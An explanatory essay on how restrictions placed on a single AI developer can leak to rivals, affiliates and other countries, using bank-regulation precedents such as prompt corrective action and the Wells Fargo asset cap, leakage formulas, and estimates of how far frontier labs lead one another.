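# Leakage when one AI developer is restricted: rivals, subsidiaries and other countries

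## What does it mean for a restriction on an AI developer to leak?

Governments have begun to limit what individual AI companies may train, what they may release and whom they may sell to. Leakage occurs when some of the activity that such a limit stops starts again elsewhere. On March 2, 2026, the US Departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services told their employees to stop using Claude, the chatbot of the AI company Anthropic, on President Trump's orders. They pointed staff to models from rivals such as OpenAI and Google, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). Employees could therefore use a rival's product for the work they had been doing with Claude.

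In that case the government acted as a customer, but a regulator's order can have the same effect. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Policymakers have little experience of what follows such a restriction in AI. Bank regulators have much more, because they have long restricted single banks without restricting their competitors.

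### How restrictions on a bank tighten

The standard American way to restrict a single bank is prompt corrective action, which tightens restrictions in fixed steps as the bank's capital falls. Capital is the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. Regulators measure it as a share of the bank's assets, usually weighted for risk so that a risky loan counts for more than a government bond.

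Congress adopted the rule in 1991, after the savings and loan crisis. Acharya, a deputy governor of India's central bank, recounted in the speech *Prompt Corrective Action* (2018) that supervisors in the 1980s had waited until so many lenders were nearly out of capital that the government had to bail the system out. A weak bank can still borrow cheaply because creditors expect the state to back it, and it tends to keep rolling over the debts of customers who will never repay. Fixed thresholds take away supervisors' option to wait.

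Title 12, section 1831o of the U.S. Code creates five categories, and each banking agency sets the numbers for them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) set those for national banks in *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013), a regulation it has since amended. The table shows two of the regulation's measures. The leverage ratio compares a bank's core capital with its total assets, without risk weights.

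| Category | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | under 8% | under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | under 6% | under 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | (same test) |

A bank drops into a lower category if it fails a single measure. For example, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $10 billion of capital has a ratio of exactly 10 percent. It is healthy, and the limits on it are light. It may not pay a dividend, or a management fee to whoever controls it, if the payment would leave it undercapitalized. If it then loses $2.5 billion, its ratio falls to about 7.5 percent, and it has 45 days to file a plan for rebuilding its capital. Any company that controls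 it must guarantee the plan, at a cost of at most 5 percent of the bank's assets. Until the regulator accepts the plan, the bank's total assets may not grow from one quarter to the next. With narrow exceptions, it also may not buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business.

If the ratio falls below 6 percent, the regulator must also take at least one action from a list that includes shrinking the bank, ending activities that pose excessive risk and dismissing managers. It must also force a share sale or a merger, cap the interest the bank pays on deposits, and restrict the bank's dealings with its affiliates (companies that control the bank, that the bank controls, or that share an owner with it), unless it finds that these steps would not help. Senior executives get no bonus without written approval. If a bank is critically undercapitalized, the regulator must either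 appoint a receiver within 90 days or document why another course would work better and renew that finding every 90 days.

Unsafe practices can also trigger restrictions. After notice and a chance for a hearing, a regulator can treat a bank that engages in them as if it were one capital category lower. India has had its own version of the rule since 2002, under which bad loans and poor profits also trigger restrictions.

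### A similar ladder for AI developers

Several writers would put AI developers on a ladder of this kind. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from Basel III, the international standards for bank capital. Each advanced model would get a score, called Effective Compute-at-Risk, for how far the damage could spread if the model went wrong:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the amount of computation used to train the model. A runs from 0 to 1 and rates how independently the model can act, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. R also runs from 0 to 1 and rates how many users and other systems the model reaches, relative to the most widely deployed one. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, with A at 0.5 and R at 0.2, would score 10²⁵. If its reach doubled, so would its score, and the developer would have to add safeguards. These range from extra independent testing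 and audits to stricter measures, such as limits on the tools a model may use, a cap on how fast the developer may deploy it, and isolation from networks. The developer would also need more safeguards if experts had spent few hours testing the model or if it behaved erratically under attack. Mehta wants the requirements to increase gradually, since a developer approaching a sudden jump may race to get past it or hide its progress.

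Mehta designed the scheme for models that developers use internally. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* shows more clearly how the harsher end of the ladder would work for released products. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published this proposal in August 2026, while Congress was considering its own measures. It would cover developers that train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Federal examiners would check each developer against minimum standards, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises the largest banks, and the government would penalize developers that fell short. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use, or recall it from service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court to extend it.

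Supervisors can use their judgment in the space between audits and emergency orders. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes that they start with a company's risk management and dig deeper when something looks wrong, for instance by trying to replicate a surprising safety test. To back this up, they would have powers to delay, modify or undo a model's release, an idea the essay takes from the work of Peter Wills.

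These plans all apply to a class of large developers rather than to a named company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also recommends this approach, arguing that models change too fast to make a good trigger for regulation and that US law has long regulated companies, notably in finance and insurance. But a ladder puts different companies on different rungs. Once one developer faces a limit that its competitors do not, it is in much the same position as a company under a firm-level sanction (a restriction on one named company), and its customers have the same reason to consider switching to a competitor.

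### Displacement and evasion

Leakage is restricted activity that reappears at a rival, in an affiliate or in another country because of the restriction. If a government office had already planned to change suppliers, its move is not leakage, even if it happens the week after an order. It is also not leakage when a rival already sells something similar. Anthropic objected in June that the method of bypassing its safeguards that led to the order would draw similar abilities out of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model under no such control. If so, the order removed less risk than it seemed to, but leakage begins only when a user who has lost Anthropic's model switches to GPT-5.5.

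Displacement is leakage in which others lawfully take up the restricted work. For example, the federal employees who moved to OpenAI's models broke no rule, and neither did OpenAI. Evasion is leakage in which the restricted company itself continues the work in breach of the restriction, for instance by selling a forbidden model under a reseller's name while running it on its own servers.

A regulator can respond to evasion with better inspection and heavier penalties, because the offender is already under its order. Displacement moves the activity to another company that has done nothing wrong, so only a rule that binds that company can address it. Evasion is also harder to detect than displacement, which usually shows up in sales figures. Finance firms bar staff from discussing work on personal messaging services so that supervisors can read work messages, but *Dedicated continuous supervision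 of AI companies* concedes that two people can still talk privately in person.

Whether a case is displacement or evasion sometimes depends on the wording of the order. Suppose a regulator forbids a company to offer a model and a sister company begins to offer it. If the order binds only the company it names, the sister company is acting lawfully, and this is displacement. If the order also forbids the company to act through affiliates, the same handover is evasion. The bank statute addresses this problem by barring an undercapitalized bank from expanding "directly or indirectly."

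### What moves, and where it goes

Restricted activity can move to a rival, which is the simplest case, or to an affiliate, as with the sister company. It can also move to another country. A developer barred from training a certain system at home can train it in a data center in a country without that rule. Mehta calls such countries regulatory havens.

Customers may need little more than a new account to switch to a competitor. Compute can move nearly as fast, because when a developer has to stop a training run, the cloud company that rented it the chips can rent them to a competitor. Staff move to work they are allowed to do. The June order covered Anthropic's non-citizen employees, and the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted in Kahn's report that it would push Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. Capital moves when an investor who had planned to buy shares in the restricted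 company buys a competitor's instead.

Engineers who change jobs take know-how with them, such as which training methods failed. Know-how can also spread without anyone moving, for instance through a published paper. A restricted developer still has a training method after it reaches a rival, but it loses any chips that go to a rival, just as a lender loses a loan that goes to a competitor.

### Shadow banks

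A shadow bank is a lender that does what banks do but is not regulated as a bank. One example is a mortgage company that raises its money from investors instead of depositors. The word "shadow" does not imply anything illegal.

Bank rules push business toward such lenders in two ways. The first is by raising the cost of lending. Suppose a regulator requires banks to fund each $100 loan with $10 of capital, which is money from their owners. Owners expect a higher return than depositors do, so the loan becomes more expensive to fund, and a lender outside the rule that puts up only $5 can charge less.

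The other is a ceiling on quantity, and prompt corrective action can act as one. The bank at 7.5 percent can get back to 8 percent by raising $500 million from its owners or by cutting its risk-weighted assets from $100 billion to $93.75 billion. Owners tend to resist paying in because, as Acharya explains, new money put into a weakened bank mostly makes its creditors safer. So the bank is likely to shrink, and the borrowers who would have received about $6 billion in loans from it have to find another lender. Some will go to other banks and some to shadow banks, and economists have tried to measure how many.

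An AI counterpart would be a developer that does nearly the same work just outside the rules. Under ARI's blueprint, a company that spent $90 million a year on training would be one. Mehta uses "shadow AI" for work that strict rules drive underground, which is closer to evasion.

### Where the comparison with banks is weak

The stated purpose of prompt corrective action is to resolve troubled banks at the least long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund, which repays depositors when a bank fails. Because the policy isn't meant to reduce lending, a borrower who moves to a sound competitor does the fund no harm. But if a restriction is meant to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, the same amount of leakage could defeat its purpose.

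The rungs are also harder to set for AI developers than for banks. Accountants can audit a bank's capital ratio, but Mehta concedes that AI capability has no balance sheet to audit, that no market continuously reprices the risk of an AI developer, and that the technology changes in weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years. A developer could dispute its rung in a way that an undercapitalized bank mostly cannot.

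Loans are close substitutes. A company that borrows $1 million from a finance company may pay a different rate, but it buys the same machine. Switching AI models can leave the user worse off. When the State Department dropped Claude, it put the older GPT-4.1 into its internal chatbot, according to The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that employees who ran customized assistants on Claude had until March 6 to switch. Work that moves to a weaker model may come out worse, or people may stop doing it. That tends to reduce leakage, though much less when a rival has an equally good model.

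Restricted AI work also has far fewer places to go than restricted bank lending. A borrower whom one bank turns away can try many other lenders, and anyone with money can start lending. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms that produce frontier models, the most capable of their time, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* puts the number at three to six. A regulator can therefore name nearly every domestic rival that might take up frontier work, and a new one is unlikely to appear within months. Capabilities have historically become cheaper to reproduce, so displacement should be weakest at the frontier and stronger just below it. Even at the frontier, one rival with a comparable model and spare chips could be enough to take up the work.

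The bank comparison fails most clearly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer has published so that anyone with enough compute can run them. A regulator can stop a bank from making new loans and make it sell or run down the old ones. ARI's recall power would work in a similar way while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. *Deployment corrections* (2023), a paper on how developers can restrict a model after release, covers only models that people reach through an interface, and calls the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open-source models. An order against the developer can stop the next version, but copies of the current one can keep running on other people's machines, in any country, because the order does not bind those people.

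## How much leakage does it take to defeat a restriction?

The leakage rate, L, compares what a restriction adds elsewhere with what it removes at the restricted company:

L = increase in activity elsewhere ÷ decrease at the restricted company

Suppose a regulator makes a developer turn away 40 million requests a day, and its rivals handle 13.3 million more than they otherwise would have. L is then one-third, roughly the rate that Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, estimated for British banks. Total use falls by about 27 million requests a day. At L = 1, all the work would move to rivals and total use would not change. L can exceed 1, for instance if rivals rent the chips that the restricted company no longer needs and use them to win new customers too. It can also be negative, if rivals get scared and cut back too.

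### The break-even rate

Two-thirds of the requests have disappeared in this example, but two-thirds of the risk may not have, because a request can be more dangerous at one company than at another. The change in total risk is

ΔR = −D·rA + L·D·rB

where D is the activity cut at the restricted company, rA is the expected harm per unit of activity there, and rB is the expected harm per unit at the company that takes up the work. Let D be 40 and rA be 1, and suppose the rival has weaker safeguards, so that rB is 1.5. Then

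ΔR = −40 + (1/3 × 40 × 1.5) = −40 + 20 = −20

Without leakage, risk would have fallen by 40. A leakage rate of one-third has therefore cost the regulator half the benefit.

The restriction does no good at all when the two terms cancel, that is, when L·D·rB = D·rA. D drops out, which leaves the break-even rate:

L* = rA / rB

Here L* is 1/1.5, or two-thirds. Above that rate the restriction raises total risk; if 80 percent of the work moved, for example, the increase would be 8. Below two-thirds, the share of the benefit that remains is 1 − L/L*.

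Because D drops out, replacing a restriction that backfires with a harsher one of the same kind only makes the loss larger. The ratio of the two risks matters far more. If the restricted company is the more dangerous one, with rA at 1.5 and rB at 1, the break-even rate is 1.5, so the restriction can backfire only if rivals add more activity than the restricted company lost. Restricting a careful company whose rivals are careless can backfire with much less leakage. Regulators could easily make this mistake if they act on faults that companies report themselves, since careful companies probably look harder for faults.

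Harm per request is hard to estimate, but a regulator needs only the ratio between the two companies' models, which it could estimate by running the same safety tests on both. Anthropic's complaint in June that the same trick would work on GPT-5.5 was in effect a claim that the ratio was close to 1. If so, the order would still have reduced risk as long as some of the work stopped for good.

So far rB, the rival's risk per request, has been fixed. If it rises, it may rise on every request the rival handles, including those it already had. Suppose the rival already handled 60 million requests a day and, in the rush to take on new customers, lets its risk per request go from 1.5 to 1.6. Total risk then falls by about 12.7 instead of 20. If the rival's risk per request reached a little under 1.8, the restriction would no longer reduce total risk, even though the leakage rate was still one-third.

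### What happens when unregulated companies change their behavior

Economists have studied this problem with models of the financial system in which a rule covers some borrowers or lenders and the rest adjust. *Macroprudential Policy with Leakages* (Bengui and Bianchi, 2019) examines rules meant to keep a whole financial system stable, using a model of a small economy that borrows from abroad. People's borrowing limits rise and fall with their incomes, which come partly from goods and services that they sell only locally. In a bad year, people with large debts cut their spending, which lowers local prices and therefore incomes. Their borrowing limits then shrink, and they have to cut spending again. Nobody takes account of their own small contribution to this spiral, so everyone borrows too much. A tax on borrowing would correct that, but the regulator can collect it from only some of the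 borrowers.

The untaxed borrowers then borrow more, because the tax has made crises rarer and milder, which makes debt less dangerous for them.

Bengui and Bianchi prove that a small tax still makes everyone better off, including the people who pay it, as long as there is some chance that the borrowing limits would otherwise bind. The extra borrowing by untaxed borrowers offsets only part of the gain. They could not say in general whether leakage calls for a higher or a lower tax, because it reduces what each unit of tax achieves but also leaves the untaxed borrowers more exposed to a crisis.

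In a longer-running version of the model, fitted mainly to data from Argentina, a crisis strikes in about 5.5 percent of years when there is no tax. A tax that reaches everyone cuts this to about 0.5 percent, and the figure is only modestly higher when half the economy escapes the tax. The regulator achieves this by making the taxed half borrow less than they would if the tax covered everybody. When few people escape, the untaxed gain about twice as much as the taxed, since they benefit from the stability without paying the tax.

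This is encouraging for regulators, but it depends on their being able to tighten the restriction further on those they can reach. An order that stops a developer completely cannot be tightened. Bengui and Bianchi also let at most half the economy escape in most of their calculations, whereas a sanction on one developer leaves every other developer outside. And they assume that untaxed borrowers cannot borrow abroad and lend the money to taxed ones, which excludes the most direct kind of leakage, where the people the rule was meant to restrict go to somebody outside it.

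*Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System* (Begenau and Landvoigt, 2021) models competition between commercial banks, which have government-insured deposits, and shadow banks, which have no such insurance. Begenau and Landvoigt raised the capital requirement for the commercial banks alone and worked out how the shadow banks would respond. The response depends on two opposing effects.

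The demand effect makes shadow banks riskier. When commercial banks must fund themselves with more of their owners' money, they take fewer deposits. Households value money they can withdraw at once, so as it becomes scarcer they accept lower interest on it, including from shadow banks. Shadow banks then borrow more because funding is cheaper.

The competition effect makes shadow banks safer. Deposit insurance subsidizes commercial banks, which helps them offer investors high returns, and shadow banks have to take risks to keep up. A higher capital requirement shrinks the subsidy, so shadow banks are under less pressure to take risks.

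With parameters fitted to American data, the demand effect was slightly stronger. When the requirement rises from 10 to 16 percent, the shadow banks' default rate rises by 7 percent, from 0.30 to 0.32 percent, while the commercial banks' rate falls by 89 percent, from 0.23 to about 0.02 percent. The financial system as a whole is safer, and 16 percent is the best level in the model. Above that level, there are few commercial bank failures left to prevent, while households keep losing deposits.

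Most of this gain comes from the commercial banks failing far less often while holding about as many assets as before, an effect that the break-even formula leaves out. Leakage cannot undo this improvement because it applies to assets that stay with those banks. An order that lets an AI developer keep selling while it fixes its safeguards is more like this capital requirement, while an order to stop selling is more like the cut D in the formula.

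Begenau and Landvoigt assume that both kinds of bank hold the same assets, and they leave the differences to later research. If shadow banks made worse loans, lending that moved to them would do more harm. Applied to AI, the assumption would be that a rival's model is about as dangerous as the restricted one, and a regulator would need to find out whether that is true.

### What the restriction is for

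Leakage harms only some of the aims that a sanction on one company can have. One aim is to get the company to fix its faults. Britain's bank regulator, for example, raised individual banks' capital requirements because of weaknesses in their organization and reporting. Aiyar and colleagues point out that leakage becomes a problem when the aim is to control the total supply of credit, because other lenders can then fill the gap. A company can still fix its faults if customers move to its rivals. Losing customers can even help by giving it a strong reason to act quickly, although it may also have less money for the work. Evasion does defeat the aim of fixing the company, because the company carries on as before.

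If the aim is to cut total risk, the break-even formula applies directly, and both displacement and evasion count against the restriction.

A regulator may also want to deter other companies. Displacement makes the punishment harsher, because the offender loses customers who may never come back. But those customers go to the companies the regulator wants to deter, and these will be careful only if they expect the same treatment for the same conduct. In Bengui and Bianchi's main model, the untaxed borrowers know they will never pay the tax, so they have no reason to hold back. By contrast, a rival AI company that takes up the restricted work may well be restricted next, and if it believes that, it might turn some of the work away. If the order seems to have more to do with who the company is than with what it did, rivals will learn little from it about what to avoid.

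The last aim is to gain time, and for that the leakage rate is the wrong measure.

### How long a stop delays the frontier

A government might stop the leading developer to delay the arrival of a more capable model, perhaps so that software companies can fix security flaws first. The total amount of AI work matters little for this goal, because one rival close behind the leader is enough to keep advancing the frontier.

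Suppose the leader would reach a certain level of capability in month t. Its nearest rival is m months behind, so the rival gets there in month t + m. If a regulator stops the leader for T months, the leader gets there in month t + T. The frontier reaches that level as soon as either of them does, so the delay is at most

min(T, m)

If a company with a 3-month lead is ordered to stop for 12 months, its rival catches up after 3 months and then moves ahead, so frontier capabilities arrive 3 months later than they otherwise would have. When the order ends, the former leader has lost a year of progress and is 9 months behind.

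None of this requires any leakage, since the rival has only done what it was going to do anyway. Leakage shortens the delay further. The rival may hire the leader's engineers, rent its chips or win its customers, and so work faster. If it works faster by a fraction s, then by the end of the stop the remaining delay is about

m − s·T

If the rival speeds up by 10 percent, the remaining delay is 3 − 0.1 × 12, or 1.8 months. A speed-up of 25 percent (m/T) eliminates the delay, and a larger one puts the frontier further along at the end of the year than it would have been without the order.

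The ceiling of m months also assumes that the rival does not slow down. A rival might slow down if it had been copying the leader's methods or was hurrying only because the leader was, and the delay could then be longer than m months.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Most public estimates of m come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, or one point roughly every 26 days.

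OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. If a regulator had stopped OpenAI for 12 months then, it might have held the frontier back for most of a year. As of mid-2026, the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, had lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which reported Epoch's findings, the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The seven-week figure is for individual models, so a company that replaced its own best model would have led for longer.

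The table gives the longest delay that a 12-month stop could have caused, depending on which developers the stop covered. It uses Epoch AI's scores up to mid-June 2026. A gap in points can be turned into time by dividing it by 14 points a year, or by counting the time since any model first reached the trailing developer's score. Where the results differ, the table gives both as a range.

| Developers stopped | Best model from anyone else | Points behind the top score | Longest delay |
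|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.3 | 1 week to 2 months |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 6.2 | 4 to 5 months |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Muse Spark (Meta) | 6.7 | about 6 months |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 8.1 | about 7 months |

Adding Anthropic to an order against OpenAI would have added several months of delay, and each further company about one more month. An order that stopped Anthropic alone would have caused no delay by this measure, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro already scored slightly higher. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic that month, but the order limited who could use the models and did not stop the company from training new ones. The scores are also uncertain, as Epoch's range for Fable 5 runs from 158 to 169, much wider than the gap between the two companies.

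The top two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were level again in the autumn. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. By November 26, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, was giving both companies 174. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, who described this as the closest Google had been to the frontier since February.

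Open-weight models are also close enough to the frontier to matter. Epoch AI found in May that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 points, which would be seven months at the usual 14 points a year, so any conversion from points to months is rough. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. By that estimate, an order that stopped every developer of closed models but not the makers of open-weight ones would delay the frontier by about three months.

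The gap between countries has been wider. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. That gap is central to the argument that regulation would give China the lead.

These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Parekh writes that insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI fear what their own unreleased models can do, and a company that hasn't released its best model may be further ahead than its public score suggests. To estimate m better, a regulator would have to examine unreleased models inside the companies.

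The lead also depends on the skill. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, by 164 to 167, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Stopping Anthropic that month would have left the overall frontier where it was, but it could have delayed progress in software engineering by two or three months. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones. Stopping closed developers to gain time against AI-assisted hacking might therefore gain about twice as much as Raschka's 93 days would suggest.

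## How much lending moved when banks were restricted?

The leakage rate of one-third in the examples above comes from a study of bank lending in Britain. From 1998 to 2007 the country's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets for each bank it supervised, and it changed those minimums one bank at a time. They ranged from 8 to 23 percent and averaged 10.8 percent. The FSA told a bank's directors about a change by formal letter and did not publish it. Aiyar and colleagues used the confidential records to follow 132 changes and see which banks lent less afterwards and which lent more.

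### British banks and foreign branches

A foreign bank can work in Britain through a subsidiary, which is a separate British company, or through a branch, which is legally part of the foreign parent. The FSA set capital requirements for subsidiaries but left branches to their home regulators, which usually required a flat 8 percent. Aiyar and colleagues had data on 104 banks subject to the FSA's requirements and 173 branches that were exempt. The branches were already lending to British companies, so a borrower could turn to one fairly easily.

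They first estimated how much a bank cut its own lending when its requirement rose, using an equation of this form:

growth in lending = β × change in requirement + γ × demand for loans + other factors

The coefficient β is the sum of the effects of requirement changes in the current quarter and the previous three, and Aiyar and colleagues expected it to be negative. They included the demand term because a bank that lends mostly to builders will lend less when building slumps, whatever its regulator does. They measured demand by employment growth in 14 sectors, weighted by how much each bank lent to each sector.

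The FSA does not seem to have raised banks' requirements in response to worsening loans. If it had, the estimate would still be misleading, since banks with worsening loans might have cut lending anyway. FSA supervisors focused on organization, systems and reporting, and changes in a bank's write-offs did not predict changes in its requirement. Adding write-offs to the equation made little difference to the result.

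When a bank's capital requirement rose by one percentage point, the growth of its lending to businesses fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points. Banks with capital well above their minimum tended to react more strongly than banks close to it, so a limit can change a company's behavior well before the company reaches it.

Aiyar and colleagues also related the branches' lending to the requirements of a comparable group of regulated banks. When the requirements went up, the branches lent more, enough to offset about a third of the cut in those banks' lending. For example, if the affected banks have £100 billion of business loans and their requirement rises by one percentage point, they lend roughly £7 billion less than they otherwise would have. The branches lend about £2.3 billion more, so total lending is about £4.7 billion lower.

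The true rate was probably higher than a third, because the estimate counts only lending that moved to the branches. A company that lost a loan might also have sold bonds, borrowed from a bank abroad or gone to a British bank whose requirement had not changed. Aiyar and colleagues argue that lenders already in the country are the strongest substitutes, because a business loan has terms written for the borrower and depends on local knowledge. This is a good reason to expect bonds and banks abroad to matter less, but it does not apply to other British banks.

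The figures also leave out loans to households and to other financial companies. Banks were moving many mortgages off their books to special-purpose companies at the time, which would have looked like a fall in lending if household loans had been included. The British economy grew throughout the period, so the study cannot show what foreign branches would have done in a recession, when they might have withdrawn from Britain.

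### American rules for large banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators tightened the rules most for the largest banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began running stress tests, in which it estimates whether a large bank would still have enough capital after a severe recession. A bank that makes riskier loans does worse in the test and needs more capital.

Cortés, Demyanyk and colleagues, in *Stress Tests and Small Business Lending*, found that stress-tested banks lent less to small businesses and charged them higher interest rates, mainly when the borrowers were risky. The banks tended to keep lending at higher rates near their branches and to leave markets where they had none. Small banks gained market share, and total credit did not fall.

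If total credit did not fall at all, the leakage rate was 1, but some small businesses that lost loans may still not have found new ones. Total lending can stay level while a struggling restaurant loses its loan and a prosperous dentist borrows more. Total lending is therefore a poor measure of the risk that regulators cared about, which depends on who the borrowers are.

Risk can also move to other banks without customers switching. Another rule adopted after the crisis, the liquidity coverage ratio, makes large banks hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. Xiao, one of the researchers who studied it, told Columbia Business School that smaller banks outside the rule began to take more liquidity risk as the large ones became more constrained. The smaller banks were putting more of the money that depositors could withdraw quickly into assets that were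 hard to sell quickly. Each of these banks matters little on its own, but there are thousands of them, so their combined risk could matter.

According to Brookings' *The evolution of banking in the 21st century*, much lending to large and medium-sized companies has moved from banks to mutual funds, insurers, vehicles that pool loans and sell shares in them and, more recently, private-credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Small community banks have lost less of their business because they lend to smaller firms. By 2017, shadow banks also made more than half of conventional mortgages in the United States.

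Growth in market share does not measure how much lending moved because of bank restrictions, although these trends are often cited as evidence of leakage. A lender may have grown because it had better software or cheaper funding, and would have done so without any new rule. The shift does show that bank lending is easier to replace than economists used to think. According to Hanson and colleagues (2024), the most widely accepted academic explanation of what makes banks special was their skill at screening and monitoring borrowers, and the growth of non-bank lending has called that explanation into question.

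### The cap on Wells Fargo

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo, then the third-largest American bank, from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion in assets it held at the end of 2017 (American Banker, *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?*). The bank's employees had opened millions of accounts and credit cards in customers' names without their knowledge. The cap was to stay until the bank had repaired its governance and risk management, and the Fed lifted it on June 3, 2025.

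The banking case most like a sanction on one AI developer is the one in which the Fed limited how much a single company could do and left its competitors free to grow.

A bank funds most of its assets with deposits, so a cap on assets also limits the deposits it can accept. In the first quarter of 2018, Wells Fargo pushed out $15 billion that other financial institutions had deposited with it, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. When the pandemic began two years later, companies drew billions of dollars from credit lines the bank had already promised them. These loans added to its assets, so it had to sell hundreds of millions of dollars of other assets to stay under the Fed's cap, according to Fox Business' *Wells Fargo sold assets to stay under Fed asset cap*. It also struggled to meet new demand for corporate financing and turned away some deposits, according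 to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard*.

Wells Fargo barely grew from the end of 2017 to early 2025, while other large banks grew by between 18.5 and 141.8 percent, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*. Most of that growth would have happened without the Fed's cap on Wells Fargo. Measuring the leakage requires knowing how large Wells Fargo would have become without the cap, which nobody can observe.

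Two estimates of the deposits Wells Fargo lost because of its asset cap are close. Capital Brief's *Wells Fargo shares rise as US Fed lifts growth cap* cites a Wall Street Journal figure that the bank might have added $400 billion if it had kept pace with national deposit growth between 2019 and 2024. *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025) reports that the finance professor Siddharth Vij, who studied the cap with a co-author, put the loss at 2.2 percent of all American bank deposits. That is about $460 billion, based on Brookings' figure that deposits were 75 percent of GDP in late 2023, or about $21 trillion.

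The $400 billion figure assumes that Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown as fast as other banks. A bank that had just admitted to opening fake accounts might well have lost customers without any cap, and deposits that left because of the scandal are not leakage. The cap also did not always constrain the bank. More than five years after the order, its chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the cap "not a material limitation" at that moment, because loan demand and deposit trends were weak. He added that "it has been and it will be again," according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*.

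For the deposits that the cap did force out of Wells Fargo, the leakage rate was probably close to 1. A company with $50 million that Wells Fargo will not take has to keep the money somewhere else. It may put some in a money-market fund, but it has to keep most of its everyday cash in a bank, and an account at another bank works about as well.

### Where the deposits went

Vij told Muccigrosso that Wells Fargo kept the deposits of households and small retail customers but gave up larger corporate deposits, many of which went to regional banks. Regional banks added about $1 trillion in deposits between 2019 and 2024, by the Journal's count. Even if all the missing $400 billion had gone to them, it would account for only 40% of their growth, and some must have gone to very large banks such as JPMorgan Chase.

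The kind of deposit that moved mattered more than the amount. Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so a large company's balance is mostly uninsured, and its treasurer has good reason to move it at the first sign of trouble. A household with $8,000 in a checking account is fully insured and doesn't have that reason. The cap therefore shifted some of the deposits most likely to be withdrawn in a panic out of one of the country's largest banks and into smaller ones.

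In March 2023 depositors ran on several of those smaller banks. A Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) study found that uninsured money had made up about 94 percent of deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, 76 percent at Signature and 74 percent at First Republic. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature each lost more than half of their deposits between March 7 and 17, according to American Banker's *FDIC: Big depositors drove run risk in 2023*. In *Size-Based Regulation and Bank Fragility*, Ruan and Vij (2025) used the Wells Fargo cap to study this weakness and concluded that tougher regulation of large banks after 2008 had contributed to it.

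The cap was one cause among several. The FDIC, which was studying the runs and not the cap, found that the top 0.5 percent of customers controlled 39 percent of the money at Silicon Valley Bank. Brookings describes how regional banks had also moved out of business lending and into long-term government bonds and mortgage securities. These carry little risk of default but lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose sharply in 2022. A regional bank could have had both problems without any former Wells Fargo customers.

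Frightened depositors then moved their money to large banks, which attracted it without paying more interest. Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende (2024) found in *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Crisis of 2023* that the banks that lost the most deposits did not get them back and cut their lending in the following months. Wells Fargo's punishment may therefore have harmed borrowers who had never dealt with it.

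The cap was meant to make Wells Fargo repair its management, and the Fed judged that the bank had done this, so leakage did not defeat that purpose. But with a leakage rate near 1, the break-even formula implies that the total risk of bank runs rises if a deposit is even slightly riskier at its new bank than at its old one. The cap could therefore have improved Wells Fargo's conduct while making the rest of the banking system somewhat less stable.

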